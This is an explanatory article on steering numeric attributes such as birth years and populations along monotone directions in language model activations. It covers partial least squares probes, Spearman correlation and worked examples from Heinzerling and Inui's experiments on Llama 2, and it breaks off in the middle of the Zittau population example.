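# Steering numeric attributes along monotone directions in language model activations

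## What does it mean to steer a number inside a language model?

Steering a language model means changing the internal values it computes as it runs in order to change the text it produces. The usual example for numeric facts is the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. Llama 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, gives the correct answer, 1902. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked the model for Popper's birth year while adding a multiple of one fixed vector to its internal values. A small multiple changed the answer to 1929, a larger one to 1957, and a still larger one to 1968. The wording of the question and the model's parameters, the billions of values set during training, stayed the same.

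The order of those answers is interesting because training text contains birth years only as scattered strings, "1902" in one document and "1929" in another, not arranged on a number line. Heinzerling and Inui wanted to know whether models form something like a number line anyway. They call a kind of quantity, such as birth year, a *numeric property*, and its value for one entity, such as 1902 for Popper, a *numeric attribute*. They also tested other properties, including population, elevation and latitude.

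### Activations, directions and the edit

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, using that list and the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

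The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an *activation*, or hidden state. In Llama 2 13B it has 5,120 entries, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 5,120 axes. (Many papers, including *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), call the representation that passes from layer to layer the "residual stream".) A single axis need not correspond to birth year, so researchers look for a *direction*, a vector u of length 1 that may combine all the axes.

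A direction has two uses. Multiplying u and an activation h entry by entry and summing the products gives u·h, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Adding a multiple of u shifts the activation:

h becomes h + αu

The number α is the *edit weight*. Its size sets how far the activation moves, and its sign sets which way.

In a toy space with two axes, an activation h = (3, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). An edit with weight 5 adds 5u to h, which gives (6, 5) and raises the reading by exactly 5, to 7.6. The reading along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −1.8. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions to sliders, whose settings change with each input. In these terms, the edit moves one slider by hand and leaves the sliders for perpendicular directions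 unchanged.

This arithmetic holds only where the edit is made. The reading along u rises by exactly α there, but the remaining layers process the shifted activation as they would any other. Because those layers are not linear, the effect on the final answer has to be found by experiment. The same formula and caveat apply to most steering work, including work unrelated to numbers. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the formula for one layer and one position in the text. Heinzerling and Inui applied their edit across five neighbouring layers and up to four neighbouring tokens, partly because later layers can undo a change made in only one place.

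Edit weights have no natural unit either, so a weight of 0.4 in one study can't be compared directly with a weight of 0.4 in another. Heinzerling and Inui report theirs on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 and 1 mark the largest edits they tried. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) used weights from −50 to 150 on a different model.

Several directions together span a *subspace*: two span a plane, three a three-dimensional slice, and so on. An edit inside a plane has two weights, h + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂. The distinction matters for birth years, because Heinzerling and Inui found the information spread over a handful of dimensions, using a regression method called partial least squares, yet pushed along only one direction at a time. They concede that such edits may be too simple for the job. (They also use the word "direction" for a subspace of several dimensions, which can trip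 up a reader.)

### Why anyone expected a direction for dates

The expectation rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. An early form of the idea dates from 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the modern version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small artificial networks.

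The linear representation hypothesis is false as a general law. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A weaker version, that *some* concepts have directions, can't be refuted by any counterexample. Lee, Canby and colleagues recommend stating the hypothesis for one model, one place inside it, one feature and one set of inputs. For example, "Llama 2 13B encodes the birth years of well-known people along u at this layer" is easier to test than "Language models represent numbers linearly."

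In October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark made the idea concrete for dates and places in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran tens of thousands of names through Llama 2 models, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted *probes* to these activations. A probe is a simple model that predicts a quantity from an activation h. A linear probe computes w·h + b, with the weights w and the constant b fitted to examples with known answers. On historical figures left out of the fitting, a linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model accounted for 83.5% of the variance in year of death, and a more flexible nonlinear probe accounted for 83.9%. Because the extra flexibility helped so little, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model encodes time linearly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can decode.

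### Prediction, control and proportion

That result is far from the Popper example, and discussions of steering often conflate three claims that lie between them.

The weakest claim is that a probe can predict the number from the activations. Even this needs care, because a probe can add structure that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a model encoded only which country a city is in, a probe could still place every city near the middle of its country by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude. The map would then come from the probe's training labels rather than from the model. To check for the analogous problem with dates, they withheld whole centuries of historical figures when fitting the probe. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the error for the largest model rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Withholding whole countries raised the error for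 the world map more, from 0.071 to 0.164, and the probes tended to get a missing country's relative position right but its absolute position wrong. The evidence for an ordered code is therefore better for dates than for places, though Gurnee and Tegmark do not regard these tests as conclusive.

A stronger claim is that shifting the activations changes the number the model outputs. Even an accurate probe cannot establish this, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. For this reason, Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation from its *use*. Gurnee and Tegmark ran an early test of use in Llama 2 7B. They picked a single neuron (one unit inside a layer) whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, then held it at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences ending "was written in 19". The predicted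 decade changed for each of the three works they show.

A direction in a model's activations can predict an attribute without giving control over the model's output. Walsh and Barkett studied Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on gambling and investment scenarios in which a gain or loss was either still open or already settled. They found a direction that separated open from settled cases, including in prompts it had not been fitted to. They then pushed along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median wager stayed the same at every edit weight they tried, positive or negative. This failure is less surprising than it would be for a direction fitted to the number being steered, because their direction encodes a yes-or-no status that the wager did not have to depend on. But *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes a failure of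 that kind, in which a birth-year probe for Llama 2 7B predicts well on the data used to fit it, yet intervening along its direction has practically no effect.

Successful steering is only limited evidence of how a model normally works. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared successful steering vectors with the change in activation when an ordinary prompt sets up the same task. The steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change for a tense-conversion task in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long for a translation task in a Llama model. When scaled down to the natural size, the vectors had almost no effect. Heinzerling and Inui partly guarded against oversized edits by limiting their edit weights to the range that activations cover in their data, but an edit can still push an activation past the end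 of that range if it is already near it.

The strongest claim is that larger shifts produce larger stated numbers, and that the size of the change tracks the size of the shift. Steering can change the number without doing this. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of personality traits and similar behaviours, reports that a trait typically grew stronger as the steering coefficient rose, peaked at a low to moderate value, and then faded as the output lost coherence. If a birth-year direction behaved this way, increasing the shift could move the answer from 1902 to 1950 and then back to 1910, which would still count as changing the number.

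Informally, Heinzerling and Inui require that small edits produce small changes, large edits produce large ones, and the sign of the edit match the sign of the change. Under their stricter formal definition, the difference between the activations of any two people with different birth years must be a positive multiple of u, and that multiple must grow as the years move apart. No real model could satisfy this literally, because two people's activations would have to differ only in birth year, and not in nationality or profession. They test a weaker consequence by varying α for one person and checking whether the stated year rises with it. Emneby and colleagues also set a target for the size of the change, which they call *intervention faithfulness*. If an intervention changes the encoded year by a known amount, the output should change by the amount the true relation predicts.

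### What the response can look like

Suppose an edit along a population direction raises the stated population of a town. These invented figures show three ways it could do so.

| Edit weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Logarithmic | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Monotone only | 10,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 | 36,000 |

Each step in the linear row adds the same amount, while each step in the logarithmic row multiplies by the same factor. The second row is called logarithmic because the edit weight tracks the logarithm of the population. The last row has a plateau and a jump, so it is only *monotone*, meaning that it never goes down. The other two rows are also monotone.

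It is hard to tell from birth years whether a model encodes numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithms of 1900 and 1950 differ by 0.0260, and those of 1950 and 2000 differ by 0.0253, so a logarithmic code for modern years would look almost exactly like a linear one. Populations make the distinction easier to see because they range from hundreds to billions, and the two codes differ greatly over that range.

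Heinzerling and Inui measure how monotone an effect is with the *Spearman correlation*, usually written ρ. It replaces each value with its rank, then computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It ranges from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones. Five of the edit weights they tried on Popper, with the resulting years, serve as an example.

| Edit weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
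|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birth year | 1902 | 1929 | 1929 | 1957 | 1968 |
| Rank of weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank of year | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |

The two answers of 1929 tie for second and third place, so each gets the average rank, 2.5. We then subtract the mean rank, 3, from every rank. The products of the paired differences sum to 9.5. The squared differences sum to 10 for the weights and 9.5 for the years, so ρ = 9.5 / √(10 × 9.5), or about 0.97. The stated year never falls as the weight increases, but the tie keeps ρ just below 1. If the last two answers had been swapped, ρ would have dropped to 0.87. If the model had answered 1902 all five times, ρ would be undefined because there would be no ranking to compare.

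The Spearman coefficient ignores the size of the changes. It would still be 0.97 if 1968 were replaced with 9999. A weak direction that moved the answer only from 1902 to 1906, one year at a time, would score 1, higher than the real direction. The linear and logarithmic rows of the population table also score 1. A high Spearman correlation therefore supports the claim about order, but the claim about size needs other evidence.

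Later research asks two questions. The first is whether the stated number follows the edit in both order and size for other people, quantities and models. The second is what the edited direction represents. Heinzerling and Inui noticed that edits along the birth-year direction also shifted answers about other quantities, and they suspected that some models have a general small-to-large scale that the context turns into years, people or metres. Birth years, populations and elevations may share one magnitude subspace, have separate ones, or show some mixture of the two.

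## How is a direction for birth year or population found?

To find a birth-year direction, researchers fit a regression to a table of examples. Each row pairs a model's activation for one person with that person's birth year, and the regression finds a combination of the activation's entries that rises with the year. Heinzerling and Inui built such a table for each of six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude.

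### The examples

The names came from an April 2022 copy of Wikidata, a free database of facts. For each property, Heinzerling and Inui drew 1,000 entities at random from the most popular tenth, as ranked by a combination of links in Wikidata and Wikipedia article length. The data are a little messy. The few dozen entries they print include the fictional Spock from *Star Trek*, with a death year of 2263, and an entry called "Lebanese" with a population of 8 million.

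They then gave the model a question about each entity, such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?", "What is the population of Akhisar?" or "How high is Sondrio?", and saved the activation at the last token of the name. This is the first activation that can draw on the whole name. In the birth-year question it comes before the word "born", when the model has processed only "In what year was Nina Foch", which could also continue with "married". Any birth-year information in the activation must therefore come from the name and the hint that the answer is a year. Leaving out the rest of the question probably loses little, because Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for a fact explicitly made little or no difference to how well a probe could predict it from the name.

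The activation comes from about 30% of the way through the layers, roughly layer 12 of 40 in Llama 2 13B. Heinzerling and Inui chose this depth by editing birth years at several layers and tokens in Llama 2 7B. The year the model stated followed the edit weight most closely (a Spearman correlation of 0.99) between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. They used the same relative depth for every property and model, which may understate how much information the activations contain about population and elevation. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes for dates and places kept improving through the first half of the layers before levelling off.

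### Stated values and true values

The regression target is the value the model outputs, even if that value is wrong. If the model outputs 1870 for someone born in 1850, the target is 1870. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their probes to true dates and coordinates instead, and Emneby and colleagues reused the 2024 Wikidata data with true birth years.

When the regression is fitted to true values, most of the model's mistakes act as noise, except when the activation contains the right year and later layers lose it. When it is fitted to the values the model states, it picks up whatever in the activation leads to the answer, right or wrong. That suits steering, where the aim is to change the answer, but a good fit is then weaker evidence that the model knows the true values. For example, if a model answered 1950 for every footballer and 1850 for every composer, its stated years would be easy to predict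 from its activations, even though most of them would be wrong.

Dropping the entities that the model gets wrong removes the need to choose between the true value and the model's answer as the target, because the two are then the same. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) did this with newer models. On the remaining entities, a regression of the same type explained more than 80% of the variance in birth years, death years and latitudes in Llama 3 8B, and in birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. But the filter removes many people. With the best of ten wordings, Llama 3 8B gave the right birth year for 72% of people and Qwen2.5 7B for only 41%. The people who remain are presumably better known, and a direction fitted to them may not work for the rest.

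### Partial least squares

Heinzerling and Inui used *partial least squares* (PLS), which finds directions in the activations using the target, such as birth year. *Principal component analysis* (PCA), a more obvious choice, ignores the target. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The largest differences between people's activations may have nothing to do with when they were born.

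Let X be the table of activations, with one row per person and one column per entry, and let Y be the column of stated years. Subtract the average from every column, so that all of them are centred on zero. For a direction w of length 1, the *scores* t = Xw give each person's position along w. PLS chooses the w whose scores have the largest covariance with Y. Up to a constant, that covariance is the dot product of w with the vector XᵀY. A dot product with a fixed vector is largest when w points the same way, so the first weight vector is

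w₁ = XᵀY / ‖XᵀY‖

where the double bars denote length. XᵀY is a weighted sum of activations, in which each person's weight is the number of years by which their stated birth year differs from the average. People born late count positively and people born early count negatively, with the most extreme years counting most.

The covariance between the scores and the target is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. PLS therefore favors directions whose scores both correlate strongly with the target and vary a lot. PCA considers only how much the scores vary. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear probe, considers only how well they correlate with the target.

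To get a second component, PLS removes from X everything that the first set of scores accounts for and repeats the calculation on what is left. After k rounds there are k columns of scores, T = XW, where the columns of W are the k weight vectors, adjusted so that they apply to the original X. The prediction is

Y ≈ TCᵀ = XWCᵀ

where C contains one coefficient for each component.

An invented example with four people, whose activations have two entries each, shows the difference between PCA and PLS. Each person's target is their birth year minus the average birth year.

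| Activation | Target | PCA score | PCA prediction | PLS score | PLS prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 10) | −30 | 10 | 0 | −3 | −30 |
| (−1, −10) | −10 | −10 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| (1, −10) | 10 | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| (3, 10) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 30 |

The first coordinate has a variance of 5, the second has a variance of 100, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component is therefore the second coordinate, which accounts for 95% of the total variance. It does not help predict the target, because the earliest-born and latest-born people both score 10 on it. The best prediction from it is the average, 0, for everyone.

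For PLS, the first entry of XᵀY is (−3)(−30) + (−1)(−10) + (1)(10) + (3)(30) = 200. The second is (10)(−30) + (−10)(−10) + (−10)(10) + (10)(30) = 0. Normalizing (200, 0) gives the weight vector (1, 0), so the scores are the first coordinates. Regressing Y on the scores gives a coefficient of 200/20 = 10, and the predictions are exact.

Real activations can be far more lopsided than this. At layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, Emneby and colleagues measured a variance of 25,570 along the top principal component, but only 3.83 along a direction that shifted the model's stated birth decade. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that their first few principal components mostly separated different types of entity. This explains why a probe built on principal components needed 50 to 100 of them, by Heinzerling and Inui's count, compared with 2 to 17 for PLS.

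Variance affects PLS too, so the number of PLS components can exceed the number of directions on which the target depends. Suppose the four activations stay the same, but the target is ten times the first coordinate plus the second, which gives −20, −20, 0 and 40. A single direction, proportional to (10, 1), still predicts the target perfectly. But XᵀY is now (200, 400), so the first PLS direction gives the noisy second coordinate twice the weight of the first and accounts for only 26% of the variance in the target. Adding a second component makes the fit perfect. Scikit-learn, the library that Heinzerling and Inui used, by default first rescales every coordinate to the same variance. That would fix this example but not the general problem, because the largest patterns in real activations can spread over many correlated coordinates.

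### How well the fits predict

Heinzerling and Inui report the *coefficient of determination*,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a stated value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. The scores almost certainly come from entities left out of the fitting. On the fitting data, an extra component can never lower R², yet the best birth-year fit for Llama 2 13B has 7 components, although they tried up to 50.

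Each cell below gives the best R², followed in brackets by the number of components that achieved it and the number needed to reach 95% of it.

| Property | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.90 (11, 6) | 0.91 (7, 4) | 0.75 (4, 2) | 0.89 (4, 3) |
| Death year | 0.82 (11, 4) | 0.84 (12, 4) | 0.61 (2, 2) | 0.80 (4, 3) |
| Latitude | 0.83 (10, 5) | 0.82 (10, 5) | 0.67 (6, 3) | 0.79 (9, 4) |
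| Longitude | 0.83 (9, 5) | 0.79 (17, 6) | 0.74 (7, 5) | 0.78 (6, 5) |
| Population | 0.73 (5, 4) | 0.79 (5, 4) | 0.67 (4, 3) | 0.76 (5, 4) |
| Elevation | 0.37 (2, 2) | 0.43 (3, 2) | 0.23 (2, 2) | 0.41 (3, 3) |

Birth year has the best fit in all four models, and elevation has by far the worst. This may be partly due to the wording of the elevation question, since "How high is Gozo?" has no obvious single answer for an island. Longitude has a different problem, because 179° east and 179° west are close together on the globe but at opposite ends of the scale. The fit is little better in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, and for longitude it is slightly worse.

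Gurnee and Tegmark's fits to true death years scored 0.785 with Llama 2 7B and 0.804 with Llama 2 13B, slightly below the 0.82 and 0.84 for fits to stated years. This gap is expected if the model's mistakes add noise, but it may have other causes, because Gurnee and Tegmark also used different people, a deeper layer and ridge regression.

With 5,120 entries per activation and only 1,000 examples, a linear model can fit almost any list of targets on its fitting data, even random ones. Heinzerling and Inui ran two controls to check that this did not explain their scores. In one, they shuffled the targets, so that each activation was paired with another entity's value. In the other, they kept the targets and replaced the activations with random vectors. Neither control produced a predictive subspace for any property, with PLS or with PCA.

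The controls show that the activations contain information about the answers, but they can't show that this information is a date. PLS could predict birth year from occupations and nationalities, much as a probe could build a map from country membership, and that predictor would also fail on shuffled data. Withholding whole centuries, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, is a better test. Heinzerling and Inui report no such test, so their evidence for an ordered scale must come mainly from steering.

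### Why the scale of the target matters

Populations are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few values are far larger than the rest. In Heinzerling and Inui's plots, the colour scale for population runs from 0 to 4,915,489,280, with marks at 19,135, 53,931, 161,694 and 867,305. The marks appear to divide the places into fifths, so about four in five places have fewer than a million inhabitants.

Suppose we fitted PLS to just five places, with populations equal to those four marks and the maximum. The average population would be 983 million, with the four smaller places between 982 and 984 million below it and the largest 3.9 billion above. Since each place's weight in XᵀY is its distance from the average, the first direction would point from the average activation of the four smaller places to the activation of the largest. The difference between a town of 19,135 people and a city of 867,305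 would hardly affect it. If we took base-10 logarithms first, the distances would be −1.7, −1.2, −0.8, 0.0 and 3.7, and differences among the smaller places would affect the direction more.

R² has the same problem because it is computed from squared errors. A high R² on raw populations could mean little more than that the regression's predictions separate a few very large populations from the rest, whereas on logarithms it would mean that they distinguish thousands from hundreds of thousands.

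Heinzerling and Inui define the target as the number the model states. They don't mention a logarithm in the long or short version of their paper or on their conference poster. Taken literally, this means they fitted raw populations rather than their logarithms. But an R² of 0.79 on unseen places would be remarkably good for a linear fit to raw numbers with this spread, where one bad prediction for a very large place could ruin the score. It is therefore unclear what the 0.79 means and whether to expect a linear or a logarithmic response to steering.

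In a later study, *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) also found population harder to fit than birth year in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted PLS to activations at the question mark, after removing wrong answers. The Spearman correlation between position along the direction and the true value was 0.84 for birth year and 0.63 for population. They suggest that populations are harder because they change over time and sources disagree about them. The heavy tail of population values could have the same effect if the study fitted raw values. In the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B the order was reversed, with 0.03 for birth year and 0.62 for population, so population is not always harder to fit. The researchers also warn that PLS distorts the spacing between points, because the target helps to choose the direction. Evenly spaced points in a PLS plot are therefore poor evidence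 that the model spaces numbers evenly.

Birth years have a milder version of the problem. Their colour scale runs from −3760 to 2468, although the marks suggest that about three-fifths of the people were born between 1832 and 1962. An R² of 0.91 means a typical error of √0.09, or 0.3 standard deviations. If a few ancient birth years raised the standard deviation to 300 years, that error would be 90 years, too large to distinguish Popper's generation from his grandparents'. Emneby and colleagues avoided this by using only people born between 1900 and 1999.

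### What "low-dimensional" means here

Heinzerling and Inui conclude that models encode almost all of their information about these properties in two to six dimensions, because that many are enough to reach 95% of the best R². This is a small fraction of the activation space's 5,120 dimensions, but the activations may not fill that space. Their *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate one activation among all the possible ones, just as two coordinates locate a point on a crumpled sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. Heinzerling and Inui cite estimates of about 10 to 70 for other language models, but there were no estimates for the four they used. They point out that if Llama 2 7B had an intrinsic dimension of 10, finding all of its latitude information in 10 dimensions would be "not surprising, but necessary".

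"Necessary" is too strong, because a curved sheet can bend through many more dimensions than it has itself, so a flat subspace of the same dimension as the sheet may not capture it. The broader point still holds. Six dimensions would be a striking concentration out of 5,120, but not out of 10.

The number of components also doesn't show how many dimensions the birth-year code has. However many components PLS uses, its prediction XWCᵀ multiplies each activation by one fixed vector, WCᵀ, so the final predictor is always a single direction. As the second version of the four-person example shows, PLS may need several components to reach that direction. Seven components are therefore consistent with either a one-dimensional birth-year code or several partly redundant codes, and regression alone cannot distinguish the two.

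Heinzerling and Inui edit along one component at a time, so the share of the fit that one component provides is the more useful number for steering. In Llama 2 13B, the first birth-year component reaches at least 50% but less than 60% of the best R², which is an R² between 0.46 and 0.55. The R² of the first population component falls in almost the same range, from 0.47 to 0.55. An edit along either component therefore follows a direction that accounts for only about half of the variation in the model's answers.

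## Does the stated number rise and fall with the push?

A component can predict a model's answers without affecting them. To test for an effect, Heinzerling and Inui took 100 new entities for each property, pushed their activations along one PLS component at a time, and recorded the number the model stated after each push.

### The 2024 protocol

For one entity and one component, the steps are:

1. Take the component's direction u from the regression on 1,000 other entities.
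2. Choose 80 edit weights, running from the lowest to the highest position that those 1,000 entities occupy along u.
3. Ask the usual question, such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", and add "One word answer only".
4. For each weight α, add αu to the activations at five neighbouring layers and up to four neighbouring tokens, and let the model answer.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 80 weights and the 80 stated numbers.

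The score for a property is the average of this correlation over the 100 entities. Testing one component therefore takes 8,000 answers, and Heinzerling and Inui settled on 80 weights as a compromise between fine steps and computing cost. The range of the weights is a convention too, since they had no principled way to choose it. (They call its ends the extreme PLS "loadings", but their explanation, that the range covers the projections of activations onto u, fits what the previous section called scores.)

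The five layers are centred 30% of the way through the model, which is roughly layers 10 to 14 of the 40 in Llama 2 13B. The four tokens are the last token of the name, up to two tokens before it, and one after it. In the birth-year question, they usually cover the name and the word "born".

Each layer adds its own output to the activation it receives, so a push at layer 10 is still there at layer 11 unless something cancels it. Without any cancellation, five pushes of αu would add up to 5αu. The natural range limits each push but not their sum, so the total shift may be larger than any difference between real entities.

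The push is applied at several layers because later layers can undo a change made at only one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took a 7-billion-parameter model and replaced the output of one attention layer, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and partly made up for the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect in several model families when they replaced the output of single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes overshot.

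Both studies removed something the model had computed, whereas steering adds something. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) came closer to steering in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They inserted artificial activations into the middle layers of three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured their lengths through the later layers. Natural activations grow moderately from layer to layer, but many of the artificial ones shrank at first. After a few more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the layers pull unusual activations back towards the regions that ordinary text produces. If the same happens to an edited birth year, a small push at one layer could fade before it affects the answer, and repeating the push would make its effect more likely to last.

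Heinzerling and Inui found two layers on either side of the centre worked best, compared with five in earlier work by others. They give no figures for the other widths. For the centre, they report the results of a coarse search using birth years in Llama 2 7B. Each cell is the correlation between the edit weight and the change in the stated year.

| Depth in the model | Last token of the name | "born" | "?" |
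|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 60% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the bottom row are a useful check. No computation uses these tokens' activations after the last layer, so an edit there can't affect the answer. Emneby and colleagues later ran a search on birth years in the same model, swapping activation components between pairs of people, and got the best results at layer 8 of 32, which agrees with this table.

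The top row shows edits at the start of the model, where the activation for the last piece of a name can hold almost no information about the person. Yet pushing it still gives a correlation of 0.93, so an ordered response doesn't show that the edited activation normally carries the birth year. The push may add a year that later layers use, whether or not one was already there.

Heinzerling and Inui used this one search to set the location for every property and model, so a weak effect on longitude, for example, could just mean that the edit was in the wrong place. They acknowledge that a fuller search would probably find better locations.

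### What the formal definition requires

Heinzerling and Inui adapted their definition from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), which covers concepts with two values, such as male and female. In that paper, a concept has a linear representation if there is one vector u such that, for every pair that differs only in that concept, like "king" and "queen", subtracting the representation of the first value from that of the second gives a positive multiple of u. The set of positive multiples of u is called the *cone* of u.

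The 2024 version for numbers reads, in slightly simplified notation:

for all pairs of entities i and j with quantities qᵢ ≠ qⱼ, there exists a vector u such that xᵢ − xⱼ = αu for some α > 0

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two activations. The order of the phrases matters. As written, the pair comes first and u may depend on it. We can then set u = xᵢ − xⱼ and α = 1, and the condition holds for any two activations that differ at all. Every property would have a linear representation, including one invented by giving each person a random number.

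Suppose instead that a single u has to serve all pairs, as in the original. Nina Foch was born in 1924 and Karl Popper in 1902. Their years differ, so the condition applies to them in both orders:

x_Foch − x_Popper = αu

x_Popper − x_Foch = βu

Adding the two lines gives 0 = (α + β)u. Since α and β are both positive, u must be zero, and a zero vector can't steer anything. This rules out one of the two readings, and the other is trivial.

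The repair is to subtract the earlier-born person from the later-born one every time, replacing qᵢ ≠ qⱼ with qᵢ > qⱼ. The further requirement for a *monotone* representation, that the multiple of u must grow as the quantities move apart, then comes for free. If h was born after i, and i after j, then

x_h − xⱼ = (x_h − xᵢ) + (xᵢ − xⱼ) = (α_hi + αᵢⱼ)u

and α_hi + αᵢⱼ is larger than αᵢⱼ because α_hi is positive.

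The repaired definition is consistent, but it would put everyone's activations on one straight line, which is too strict for any real model. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by comparing only pairs that differ in a single concept. Birth years have no such pairs, because no prompt produces the activation of a Karl Popper born in 1929 but otherwise the same. Lee and colleagues similarly object that definitions based on such pairs do not extend naturally to features like one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

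A more realistic definition would let the birth year be one of several contributions to an activation. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes

x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

where z is the quantity, ξ stands for everything else about the entity, and the functions φ and η turn them into vectors. If φ(z) = f(z)u for some increasing function f, the quantity has a monotone direction and the rest of the activation can be anything. Modell also allows φ to trace a curve through several dimensions. He fitted such a curve to the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, and moving activations along it influenced the years that the model stated. A single straight direction is therefore only the simplest possibility. (His method assumes that z and ξ are statistically independent, which is doubtful for people, since there were no medieval film directors.)

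The steering experiment tests how editing an activation affects the number the model states for an entity. Let F(α) be that number after an edit with weight α. The claim is that F(α) ≤ F(α′) whenever α < α′. Heinzerling and Inui describe the edited activations as a series prepared to satisfy their definition, and they do satisfy it, because h + 0.1u, h + 0.2u and so on lie in order along u by construction. The experiment can therefore show how the rest of the model responds to activations arranged in this way, but not whether the model's activations for real people are.

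### Karl Popper

Heinzerling and Inui list Llama 2 13B's answers for Popper when its activations are steered along each of six birth-year components, at 21 weights from −1 to 1. The table includes four of the components, which are enough to show the range of behaviour. It omits some rows that repeat their neighbours, but the correlations use all 21 weights.

| Edit weight | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 | Component 6 |
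|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1955 | 1968 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1957 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1902 | 1882 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 | 1902 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1902 | 1882 | 1902 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 | 1901 |
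| −0.7 | 1619 | 1902 | 1880 | 1906 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1880 | 1906 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 | 1906 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Component 5 comes closest to controlling the year reliably. The year never moves the wrong way, and the correlation is 0.98 instead of 1 only because of ties. With 21 weights and these ties, any sequence that never reverses scores √(744/770), or 0.98. The response is still uneven, since the full upward push adds 110 years and the full downward push removes 22.

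Along component 1, the year first falls as it should, from 1902 to 1882. Between −0.3 and −0.4 it drops to 1619, where it stays until −0.7. At −0.8 it rises to 1888, although the downward push is stronger, and then it falls again to 1815. This violates the claim under test, since F(−0.7) is lower than F(−0.8). The correlation is still 0.91 because it compares ranks, and the four answers of 1619 take the four lowest ranks, only a few places from where they belong.

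Component 2 scores lower, at 0.87, although its answers never reverse direction. Pushing it one way raises the year to 1955, but pushing it the other way has no effect, and the 13 tied answers of 1902 lower the score. A component that violates monotonicity therefore outscores one that satisfies it. Component 6 has a different fault, since pushing it hard in either direction makes the model give Popper a later birth year.

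Heinzerling and Inui note that the component that best predicts birth years is not the best one for steering them. They don't say which component their averages come from, which makes the averages hard to interpret. If they picked the most monotone component for each property after seeing the test results, the averages would be too high.

### Zittau

The other worked example is the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, along the first population component in the same model.

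| Edit weight | Stated population |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 7.5 billion |
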